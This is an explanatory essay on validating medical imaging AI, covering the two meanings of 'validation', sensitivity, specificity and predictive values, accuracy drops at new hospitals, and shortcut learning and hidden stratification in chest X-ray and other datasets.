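# Representative, quality-controlled imaging datasets for validating medical AI

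## What is a validation dataset, and what does it measure?

Medical imaging AI is software that takes an image of the body (such as a chest X-ray, CT scan or scanned tissue slide) and returns a judgement about it, such as "cancer" or "no cancer", a probability of stroke, or an outline of a tumour. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first computer-aided diagnosis device for imaging, a mammography program, in 1998, and radiology made up 87% of the AI devices it authorised in 2022, according to Samala, Drukker and colleagues (2024), in *AI and machine learning in medical imaging*.

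A validation dataset is a collection of images used to test whether medical AI software works. The images played no part in building the software, and each is paired with an answer established separately, for example by biopsy. Testers run the software on the images and count how often its answers match the established ones. They use the result to estimate how well the software will do on future patients, and the estimate is good only to the extent that those patients resemble the ones in the dataset.

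### From training to external validation

A system for grading prostate biopsies is a good example because *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* sets out its developers' plan for which hospitals' patients would serve which purpose. Pathologists normally examine thin needle samples of the prostate under a microscope and grade any cancer by how aggressive it looks. The system works from scanned slides of the same samples.

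The first step is training. The model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers. A training program feeds it a slide, measures how far its output is from the correct grade, and shifts each adjustable number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with slide after slide, many thousands of times. For the prostate system, the training slides came from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, Stavanger University Hospital in Norway, Capio S:t Göran Hospital in Stockholm, and a population screening trial called Stockholm3, which supplied the most.

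Training leaves some choices open, such as how large the network should be, how long to train it, and what score should raise an alarm. Developers try different variants and keep the one that does best on a separate group of patients, the tuning set. The prostate team drew theirs from Radboud, Stockholm3 and a further hospital, Karolinska. The chosen variant's score on the tuning set overstates how well it will do on other patients. If a team tries fifty variants, the best one owes part of its lead to luck with the patients in the tuning set.

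Developers freeze the model and run it, ideally once, on data from patients they kept out of training and tuning. When those patients come from the same hospitals as the training data, this is called internal validation. It catches overfitting, where a model fits the quirks of its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. It catches little else, because the new patients' data came from the same scanners and laboratories, and often the same doctors supplied the reference answers.

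External validation repeats the test on patients from a different hospital, region or period. Walston, Seki and colleagues (2024), in *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine*, call a test set "temporal" if it differs from the training data in time and "geographic" if it differs in place. The developers of *FenoParasite*, a system that finds parasites in microscope images of stool samples, tested it on fresh specimens but did not call the test external because the institution, equipment, staining protocol and operators had not changed. They called it a "prospective pilot validation" and left external validation to independent laboratories.

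### Two meanings of one word

Machine-learning engineers usually use "validation set" to mean the data for tuning a model, whereas clinicians use "validation" to mean checking the finished product. Walston and colleagues trace the history of both usages. The engineers' sense appears in Brian Ripley's 1996 definitions, in which a validation set is for tuning a classifier and a test set is only for assessing a fully specified one. Medical researchers had meanwhile worked with simpler statistical models that had little to tune, so for them "validation" could only mean the final test.

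The two meanings of "validation" became mixed up when deep learning reached the medical journals. In 2016, Gulshan and colleagues reported in *JAMA* an algorithm that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, using the terms "tuning set" and "validation set". A later reproduction study called the same two sets the "validation set" and the "test set". *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2020) examined 201 papers on diagnostic imaging AI that used the word. The word meant tuning in 118 papers, testing in 74, and both in 9. The proportions were almost the same in medical and non-medical journals, so readers can't infer the meaning from the kind of journal. A reader who mistakes a tuning score for a test score will think the model is better than it is.

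Regulators also differ on what "validation" means. In its draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA uses the word for objective evidence that a device meets the requirements of its intended use, and asks manufacturers not to use it for training and tuning. The regulation it quotes for this definition was due for large-scale replacement in February 2026. Under Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, "validation data" are used for tuning, and "testing data" are used for the independent check before a product reaches the market. The 2024 update of a widely used reporting checklist, *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, by Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, discourages the word "validation" and prefers "internal testing" and "external testing". The clinicians' sense of "validation" is the one that bears on whether a product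 works, and "tuning set" is an unambiguous name for the data used in tuning.

### What one record holds

Each record in a validation dataset consists of an image and the information a tester needs to interpret the model's answer.

Hospitals mostly store scans in DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), the common file standard that lets one manufacturer's scanner work with another's archive. A DICOM file contains the picture and a header, which has labelled fields for technical metadata such as the scanner's manufacturer, the slice thickness and the X-ray tube voltage. Under the CLAIM checklist, researchers should report details of this sort. Testers can use them to check whether a model makes more errors on scans from one make of machine or on scans with thick slices.

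The dataset also records each patient's age, sex, relevant history and hospital, with a code in place of the name. The code is essential because one MRI examination contains many neighbouring slices that look nearly alike, and without a code nobody can be sure that a patient's slices are not in both the training and test sets.

The last part is the reference label, the answer that counts as correct. It may come from biopsy, patient follow-up, or a panel of readers. *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets* (Sourlos, Vliegenthart and colleagues, 2024) suggests also recording whether a person, a program, or the two together produced the label.

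Real datasets often lack some of this. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) compares several model families on brain tumour MRI, with careful attention to duplicate images. But its external test uses only 1,675 images from one dataset, which overlaps with public data and whose origin the researchers could not fully verify. They had no demographic, scanner or acquisition metadata, and had patient identifiers for only one of the underlying sources. The test therefore could not reveal whether a model fails on a particular manufacturer's scanners.

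### The two-by-two table

Suppose a validation dataset has 1,000 patients, half of whom have the disease, and the model either flags or clears each one. All the results fit in four cells:

| | Disease present (500) | Disease absent (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 450 true positives | 50 false positives |
| Model clears | 50 false negatives | 450 true negatives |

The columns give two standard measures. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the model flags, 450 of 500 or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears, also 90%. The rows show how often a positive or negative result is correct, which is what a doctor with a result would want to know. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are ill, 450 of 500, and the negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who are well. Prevalence is the share of the whole group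 with the disease, 50%.

In this table all the percentages except prevalence come out at 90%, which is an accident of the even split. Keep sensitivity and specificity at 90% and change only how common the disease is among 1,000 patients:

| Prevalence | Ill and flagged | Well but flagged | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
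| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 98.8% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8.3% | 99.9% |

At 1% prevalence only 10 of the 1,000 patients are ill, and the model finds 9 of them. But it also wrongly flags a tenth of the 990 healthy ones. Of 108 flags, 99 are false alarms. The model is exactly the same in every row. In general, with prevalence $p$,

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

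and at low prevalence the second term in the denominator swamps the first. For a flag to be right even half the time at 1% prevalence, a model with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.1%.

Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is misleading here. At 1% prevalence, a program that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate, while the model in the table is 90% accurate. This is one reason to report the four counts themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review of a neighbouring field, often had to reconstruct the table from other reported figures, and for many of the tests there were too few figures to do so.

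Test sets seldom match the prevalence of ordinary practice, because at natural rates they would contain very few diseased cases. *A Data Set and Deep Learning Algorithm for the Detection of Masses* describes a 2021 collection of breast tomosynthesis scans (a layered form of mammography) in which 39 of the 4,362 training patients had cancer, about 0.9%. At that rate, a test set of 418 patients would include three or four cancers. The researchers included 30 by deliberately adding diseased cases, a practice called enrichment. Enrichment does not change sensitivity and specificity if the extra cases are typical, but it does change predictive values, which a tester has to recalculate for the prevalence at the intended clinic. Even with 30 cancers, each one that a model misses lowers its measured sensitivity by more than three percentage points.

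Most models output a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, so each threshold produces its own two-by-two table. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the results at all thresholds in one number. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The AUC equals the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

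The first table gives a simple case if we treat "flag" and "clear" as the only two scores. If we draw one patient from each column, the model ranks the pair correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. It gives both patients the same verdict with probability 0.18, which counts as half a success, so the AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. The AUC does not depend on prevalence or on the choice of threshold. If every score at a new hospital were half its usual value, the AUC would not change, but a threshold chosen at the old hospital could miss a large share of patients with the disease.

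### The claim to be tested

Many people in the field think that models have become easy to produce, but that a shortage of validation data, which are still hard to produce, now limits evaluation.

AI agents, programs that write and run their own code, can now build medical imaging models fairly well. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, December 2025) tested agents on 20 tasks from medical imaging competitions, with 24 hours per task. Most submissions landed in the 0th percentile, though they were compared only with the ten or so best human entries. *Towards Autonomous and Auditable Medical Imaging Model Development* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) described a system that produced a valid model for all 20 tasks, with the same time limit and a single graphics processor. On outlining stroke damage in MRI scans, the system scored 0.71 on a scale of overlap from 0 to 1, compared with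 0.04 for the best earlier agent and 0.79 for the human reference. It matched or beat the human reference on four tasks. *Can Coding Agents Build Robust Baselines?* (Moris and Orlando, August 2026) reported competitive models built in two to seven days each. A researcher reviewed every stage, but nobody had to edit the modelling code by hand.

The competitions' real test sets are not public, so the 20-task benchmark takes its test cases from the public training data. This is internal validation, and it makes the comparison with human scores approximate. Moris and Orlando could submit some of their models to hidden test sets, but two of their three data sources had no patient identifiers, so they had to split those images between training and tuning at random.

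Sourlos and colleagues write that most research groups and companies have limited access to the data that external validation requires, and Samala and colleagues list data quality and quantity among the most important obstacles in the field. Reviews in two fields found little external validation. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) reports that 19.6% of the surgical AI papers at a leading 2023 conference tested on data from outside the training distribution, such as another centre, and 54.4% did not; the reviewers could not tell for the rest. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* cites a review that found external validation in fewer than one in five AI studies on ovarian masses.

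A low rate of external testing could mean that suitable datasets don't exist, or that they exist but researchers have no reason to use them. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* supports the second explanation, arguing that detailed evaluation standards are available but researchers apply them inconsistently and hardly anyone enforces them. If weak incentives are the main constraint, most new datasets will go unused. Head and neck cancer could help test this. *Personalized Treatment of Head and Neck Cancers* attributes the lack of external validation in that field to the difficulty of getting data, and points to HECKTOR 2022, a public dataset from several centres. If a data shortage was the obstacle, external validation should have become routine for the kinds of model that dataset can test, but if it remains rare, weak incentives are the better explanation.

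Lenient rules would also count against the claim. A manufacturer that has good external data, or could buy them, may still win approval without showing them to anyone. Collecting more images would then change little until the rules changed. The remaining alternative explanation is that the systems fit poorly with clinical work. Samala and colleagues warn that a system can pass every conventional test and still not be ready for the clinic, where workflow, cost and legal liability also matter. Evidence for this explanation would be models that did well on large, varied external datasets but that doctors ignored or used without benefit to patients.

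## How much does accuracy change at a new hospital?

When researchers test a model on patients from another hospital, its accuracy usually falls. In published studies, AUC typically drops by a few hundredths, and in the best-known review about a quarter of models lost 0.10 or more. These figures are less reliable than they seem because a score depends on the patients and labels in the test set as well as on the model.

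### The 2022 review

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, searched PubMed for papers from January 2015 to April 2021 in which a deep learning model made a diagnosis from images alone and was tested on external data. They found 83 studies of 86 algorithms, nearly three quarters of which used X-rays or CT scans. They subtracted each algorithm's external score from its internal one, and called a loss of at least 0.05 "modest" and a loss of at least 0.10 "substantial".

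Seventy of the 86 algorithms (81%) scored lower on the external data. Forty-two (49%) lost at least 0.05, and 21 of those 42 (24% of the total) lost at least 0.10. The 24% is part of the 49%, which is easy to miss: *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on testing lung nodule software, presents them as separate groups. A radiology news site gave the spread in both directions, in AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, and its percentages convert to these counts:

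| Change in AUC on external data | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Rise of 0.10 or more | 1 |
| Rise of 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 |
| Change of less than 0.05 | 40 |
| Fall of 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 |
| Fall of 0.10 or more | 21 |

There were 42 falls of 0.05 or more and only 4 rises of that size. Chance alone would produce about as many large rises as large falls, so most of the falls have a systematic cause.

The reviewers found no feature of the studies that was associated with a larger or smaller drop in accuracy. Neither the size of the training set nor the number of hospitals that supplied it made a detectable difference. I would not conclude from this that training on more hospitals is useless. The review could easily have missed a real effect, because the 86 algorithms covered many diseases and body parts, and the external datasets were much smaller than the development ones, which made each measured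 drop noisy.

### Reviews since 2025

Later reviews also find that accuracy falls at new hospitals. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) covers 78 studies of software that recognises the standard views in a pregnancy scan. Twenty-seven of the studies included a test at an outside centre, where accuracy fell by a median of 0.064. The middle half of the falls lay between 0.031 and 0.118.

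Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found a smaller median fall in AUC, about 0.03, but only six studies met their criteria. Their table also mislabels a model for nose and throat scans as a prostate cancer detector, so their figures need some caution. A large fall in specificity may not show in a median AUC. In one of the six studies, a program that finds neck fractures on CT kept its sensitivity at a new site (86%, compared with 85% at the original site), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70% on older trauma patients. At its original specificity, it would have raised about 3 false alarms among the 50 external patients without a fracture. It raised 15, which is too many to attribute to chance.

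Pooling internal and external scores from different studies can hide a loss of accuracy at a new hospital. *Performance of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Occult Nodal Metastasis*, a July 2026 review of models that predict whether mouth cancer has spread to the lymph nodes, found consistently higher internal scores in the studies that tested on both internal and external data. The ranges it reports, AUCs of 0.71 to 0.96 internally and 0.81 to 0.92 externally, don't show this difference. The same problem affects *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer*, a November 2026 review in which pooled sensitivity was 0.77 on internal data and 0.73 on external data. The two pools contain different sets of models, and the uncertainty range for the external figure, 0.61 to 0.81, includes the internal one.

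*Metadata Insufficiency and Reporting Deficits in Medical AI Generalization* (2026), a July preprint, examines which features of a study predict the drop, a question Yu and colleagues left open. It reports a median AUC loss of 0.09 across 100 studies. The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict each study's loss from up to 13 features, such as training set size and type of network, and tested it on studies left out of the fitting. They measured the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average loss every time. R² was −0.34 with three features and −0.61 with all 13, so the predictions were worse than guessing the average. The researchers conclude that published papers contain too little information to explain the drops.

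The methods do not support that conclusion. The ten-year search returned exactly 100 records and the researchers excluded none of them, whereas Suleman and colleagues started from 342 records covering three and a half years and kept six. A results table marks six of the 13 features "not extracted", including the type of scan and the size of the external dataset, although the full model supposedly used all 13. Even with complete reporting, a flexible model fitted to a hundred noisy numbers often has a negative R². The preprint singles out one feature, whether developers had added altered copies of images to the training data, but that finding comes from the same failed model. I would give the 0.09 no weight beside Yu's figures.

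### Why reviews disagree on how often anyone checks

*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) found that 40 of 213 studies (18.8%) included external validation. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 of 91 did (75.8%), and describes this as a marked increase from the 6–10% in earlier reports.

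The gap may come from the reviews' search terms. Sulaimanov's review included only papers that matched at least one of the terms "bias", "external validation", "generalizability", "reproducibility" and "data leakage". Researchers who never tested on outside data have less reason to use those words, so their papers were more likely to be missed. Brak and colleagues searched for brain tumours, MRI and machine learning with no such filter, and they included engineering databases as well as PubMed. The 75.8% is therefore roughly the rate among papers that already discuss validation. Publication dates do not explain the gap, since Sulaimanov's studies are all from 2025 and 170 of Brak's 213 appeared in 2024 or later.

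The definition of an external test may be another cause. Brak and colleagues counted a test on a second public dataset as external, and most of their 40 studies did only that. Some trained on one year's edition of BraTS, a public collection of brain tumour scans released for an annual competition, and tested on another year's. BraTS editions reuse patients from earlier ones, so unless the researchers removed the overlap, the model may have been trained on some of the test patients. A second public dataset can be a proper external test if it comes from a different hospital and shares no patients with the first.

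A stricter definition would lower Brak's 18.8% and widen the gap. It would also lower Sulaimanov's figure, but probably not by enough to close the gap. Only nine of the 91 studies relied on public datasets. Even if all nine were counted as externally validated, removing them from that count would leave 60 of 91, or 66%.

### What a drop can mean

If a model scores 0.95 at its home hospital and 0.85 at a new one, the drop could have several explanations. The most obvious is that the model performs poorly on the new patients.

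Accuracy may drop at a new hospital because the internal score was too high. *Limited capability of MRI radiomics to predict primary tumor histology* (2024) demonstrated this with models that predicted from a brain scan where in the body a tumour had started. When the researchers deliberately split their data incorrectly, so that information about test cases leaked into training, the internal result was almost perfect, but that performance vanished on an outside hospital's scans. In *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* (October 2026), researchers trained the same models on the same brain MRI images with and without leakage. Accuracy was 3 to 8 points lower without it, but hardly changed on images that shared no patient or copy with the training data. Before blaming a new hospital, it is worth repeating the internal test with all of each patient's images, and all copies of an image, on the same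 side of the split.

Chance is the easiest explanation for a change in accuracy to check, because a confidence interval shows how far luck alone could move a score. For example, a model with a true sensitivity of 90% at every hospital will score 84% or lower on about one in eight external datasets that contain 50 cancers each.

Harder cases are more difficult to detect, because the model's own scores don't reveal them. One solution is to have doctors read the same images. In *An interpretable ultrasound-based deep learning system for early breast cancer*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an AI on images from diagnostic examinations at three Chinese hospitals and tested it on women from a screening programme at two others. The AI's AUC fell from 0.953 to about 0.80. Because the screening cases were harder, the AUC of five radiologists fell even further, from 0.919 to 0.751 and 0.670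 at the two screening hospitals. The radiologists read only 200 cases across the three test sets, so their scores at each hospital are rough estimates.

Another solution is to train a second model at the new hospital and compare the two on the same patients. An experiment from about 2019, reported in AuntMinnie's *Accuracy of AI algorithms may drop with independent data*, did this in both directions with chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Rhode Island Hospital. The networks sorted the images into normal and abnormal, with these AUCs:

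| | Tested on NIH images | Tested on Rhode Island images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on NIH images | 0.900 | 0.924 |
| Trained on Rhode Island images | 0.855 | 0.960 |

Both models did worse than the local model when tested at the other hospital, and by similar amounts. Down each column of the table, where the patients and labels stay the same, the outside model trails the local one by 0.045 on the NIH images and 0.036 on the Rhode Island images. Along the rows, which are the usual comparison, the NIH model appears to generalise, improving by 0.024 at the other hospital, while the Rhode Island model appears to fail badly, losing 0.105. The rows differ this much because the Rhode Island images were the easier test. Even the column comparison may slightly overstate the loss, since a local model may owe part of its lead to having learned quirks of its own hospital's images.

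The reference standard may also change between hospitals. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) tested three networks trained on mammograms from Duke University, using images from Emory University and from iCAD, a software company. Biopsy determined whether a mass was cancer at every site, and AUC for predicting cancer fell by 0.12 on average. The networks also classified the edge of each mass as smooth, blurred or spiky, a judgement made by radiologists. On this task, the main model's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.63 at Emory and 0.70 at iCAD. One radiologist had labelled all of the Duke training images, while the Emory and iCAD labels came from those organisations' own records. The much larger fall on this task would be expected if radiologists at different sites classify edges differently, although edges could also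 just be harder to learn. Having one panel relabel a sample from every site would help to distinguish these explanations.

Chance could explain the drop here too. Duke's internal test had only 78 images, and the confidence intervals for cancer prediction overlapped at all sites. Accuracy fell for all three models, but they were tested on the same images, which is much weaker evidence than three separate tests.

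If the internal score was unbiased, the sample is large and neither the cases nor the labels have changed in difficulty, the remaining likely cause is the model, and it helps to know what the model is sensitive to. *Beyond Benchmarks* alters a set of CT scans to imitate different scanner settings. The patients and labels stay the same, so any change in the score must come from the images. The alterations only approximate what a real scanner does, and they can't show whether the model does worse on a different kind of patient. Almost no studies report this sort of test. Brak and colleagues looked for results under added noise, lower resolution or a change of scanner, and found none that they could extract from the 213 studies.

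### Models that held up, and who chose the test

Some models perform about as well or better at a new hospital. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, an April 2026 review of AI for a cancer of the eye, describes three models with external tests. One model's score fell from 0.885 to 0.880, another's rose from 0.849 to 0.861, and the third's rose from 0.864 to 0.931, possibly because tumours turned cancerous at different rates in the two groups of patients. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers*, a September 2026 review, describes a model that reads brain MRI, whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at a hospital in Jammu, India.

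A rise in accuracy needs as much explanation as a fall. Yu and colleagues warned that high external scores can mislead, in passages quoted by Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*. The algorithm with the largest gain in their review was tested on a public breast ultrasound dataset full of very straightforward examples. Text printed into the images can also give away the diagnosis.

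Researchers usually pick the external dataset themselves and decide whether to publish, and both choices could make published drops in accuracy smaller than the true ones. A model that performs badly at the second hospital may never reach a journal, and Sulaimanov and colleagues note that many studies used external data from nearby institutions or similar processing pipelines. In Brak's review, tumour-outlining models that were externally validated scored slightly higher than those that were not (an overlap of 0.905 against 0.887). The difference could easily be due to chance, but this kind of selection would also produce it. Published drops could also overstate the effect of moving to a new hospital. Models get published because their internal scores are high, and a high score is partly luck, so scores would fall somewhat on the next test even if the new hospital were no different.

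One way to avoid this problem is to report results for every combination of network, training collection and test collection. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven types of network on each of four public chest X-ray collections, from Boston, Stanford, the NIH and a hospital in Spain, and tested each network on the other three. Of the 84 external AUCs, 81 are lower than the same network's internal AUC, and 71 (85%) are lower by at least 0.10, compared with 24% in Yu's review.

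Selection may account for part of that difference, but the experiment has other problems. Programs extracted most of the labels from written reports, using different rules for different collections, and two radiologists who checked a sample often disagreed with the labels. Labelling can't fully explain the results, because the same program labelled the Boston and Stanford images, and networks trained on Boston images still scored only 0.50 to 0.58 on Stanford images, close to chance. A technical difference in how the image files were prepared seems more likely. Results also varied widely between similar networks. Of two networks from the same family, both trained on Stanford images, one scored 0.590 on the Spanish images and the other 0.880, which was better than its score on Stanford images. Each network was trained only once, so it is unclear how much of that gap would remain if the training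 were repeated.

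## How do narrow datasets mislead?

Accuracy often falls at a new hospital because the network learned to rely on features that predicted the label in its training data but are not signs of illness. Researchers call these features shortcuts. A letter in the corner of an X-ray can be a shortcut if the hospital that prints it has sicker patients.

A test exposes a shortcut only if it includes patients for whom the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and narrow datasets lack those patients. A dataset is narrow if some kinds of patient, or some combinations of patient and machine, are common in the target population but rare in the dataset, so even a collection of 100,000 images can be narrow. Narrow data can mislead even when the model uses no shortcut, if the missing patients are the difficult cases.

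### Recognising the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the NIH Clinical Center and 1.0% of those from a patient care network in Indiana.

A network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals combined, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. The combined AUC is higher because it includes comparisons between an ill patient from one hospital and a healthy patient from the other, and a model can get most of those right just by telling the hospitals apart.

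In an invented example, two hospitals each send 1,000 patients. At hospital A, 40% have the disease, and at hospital B, 5% do. A useless model ignores the lungs and gives every patient from A a score of 1 and every patient from B a score of 0.

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (score 1) | 400 | 600 |
| Hospital B (score 0) | 50 | 950 |

Pairing each ill patient with each healthy one gives 450 × 1,550 = 697,500 pairs. The model ranks 400 × 950 = 380,000 of these correctly, because the ill patient is from A and the healthy one from B. It ranks 50 × 600 = 30,000 the wrong way round. In the other 287,500 pairs, both patients come from the same hospital, so their scores tie, which counts as half a correct ranking. The AUC is therefore (380,000 + 143,750) / 697,500, or 0.75. Within either hospital every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.50.

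The same sum works for any feature that a patient either has or lacks:

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of ill patients with the feature} - \text{share of healthy patients with it})$$

Here the feature is "comes from hospital A", which is true of 89% of the ill patients and 39% of the healthy ones. When Zech and colleagues did the equivalent calculation on their real data, ranking patients only by their hospital's average pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861, higher than the trained network achieved within either hospital.

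The researchers trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it was right on 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. It did not need the metal markers that technicians place on patients to show left and right, which differ in style between hospitals. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

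The same thing can happen inside one hospital. Another network correctly classified all 6,254 test images when sorting Mount Sinai's portable X-rays into inpatient and emergency ones. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white inverted. Pneumonia rates were also higher for inpatients (41.1%) than for emergency patients (32.8%).

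A network that can recognise a hospital does not necessarily use that ability to predict pneumonia. To find out, the researchers assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of every group overall, but they varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. They then trained a network on each group:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
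|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did at the two hospitals, but none of that improvement carried over to Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the rise in the middle column is too large and regular to be chance.

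A network is not necessarily wrong to take a hospital's pneumonia rate into account, since doctors also expect more pneumonia on a ward than in an outpatient clinic. But a doctor at Mount Sinai already knows where the patient is and needs to know which patients there are ill. The AUC within each hospital measures how well the network identifies them, unlike the pooled AUC. Pooling did not visibly harm the network. The one trained on all the NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for networks trained on one hospital's images. But its internal score of 0.931 was far too high as a forecast of its performance there.

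### When each diagnosis has its own source

Early COVID-19 research was an extreme case of this problem. Many teams took their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another. In the formula above, the feature "comes from the first collection" is then true of every ill patient and no healthy one, so a model can reach a perfect AUC of 1 just by recognising the collection.

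DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a COVID-19 X-ray detector. They took 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites, and negative images from the NIH collection. The networks did very well on held-out images from the same mixture, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because one team had published both the positives and the negatives, all from the same region. These networks also did well on images from their own dataset and badly on images from elsewhere. The Spanish negatives came from a single hospital and an earlier period, while the positives came from several hospitals.

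Neither network size nor a difference in the task explained the gap. Simpler models had the same gap, so it was not limited to very large networks, which might be unusually prone to shortcuts. Figures in scientific papers tend to show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

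They also edited the images directly. In one pair of X-rays, swapping the left-right markers between an infected and an uninfected patient lowered the predicted odds of COVID-19 about 280-fold for the infected patient and raised them about a million-fold for the uninfected one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had so large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the frame, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the odds.

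These mistakes were common. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) searched for papers on COVID-19 and chest imaging from January to October 2020 and reviewed the 61 that documented their methods well enough. They judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Sixteen papers drew their comparison patients from a pneumonia dataset of children aged one to five, usually without mentioning it, so a model could score well by telling children from adults. They also cite an experiment in which a model could identify the collection an image came from, with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.9997, even after researchers had removed the lungs from the images. Only 13 of the 61 papers included an external test, and one of those tests reused training data.

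Careful collection reduces the problem. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each test for one shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, the shortcut is present. COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, had shortcuts in both sharpness and contrast, while three datasets curated by medical professionals had neither. One of these three, BIMCV, also supplied the positive images for DeGrave's Spanish dataset, so a dataset can pass the check and still contribute to a shortcut when combined with images from elsewhere. The check also covers only the features its designers thought of.

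### Treatment as a clue

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung. Doctors usually treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. Many pneumothorax images in a hospital's archive show patients who already have a drain, which is much easier for a network to find than a thin rim of air.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH X-rays, with an overall AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. He then checked every pneumothorax in the test set for a drain and found one in 80% of them. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while one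 treated with a drain is usually harmless, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

The researchers call this hidden stratification. One label covers several groups that look different, nobody has recorded which image belongs to which group, and a good average hides the model's poor performance on one of them. The same paper contains a milder example with hip fractures. A network found 98.1% of 643 fractures, so it missed about 12. About 7 of those were among the 81 cervical fractures, one type of hip fracture, where sensitivity was 91.1%. The network found 90.0% of the 38 fractures that the radiologist called subtle. Overall sensitivity can stay high even when a network fails on a group this small. If a network missed all 38 subtle fractures and found every other one, its overall sensitivity would still be 94%.

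Testers can look for such groups in three ways, all of which require relabelling only the test set. Experts can list the important subtypes in advance and label them, which is thorough but slow and misses any subtype they did not think of. A radiologist can study the model's errors for a pattern, as happened with the drains, but may not notice a rare group. Software can also cluster the images by the network's internal representation of them, so that testers can compare error rates between clusters. In the pneumothorax dataset, 84% of the images in the low-error cluster showed drains, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. On a dataset of bone and joint X-rays, clustering failed to separate the known subtypes.

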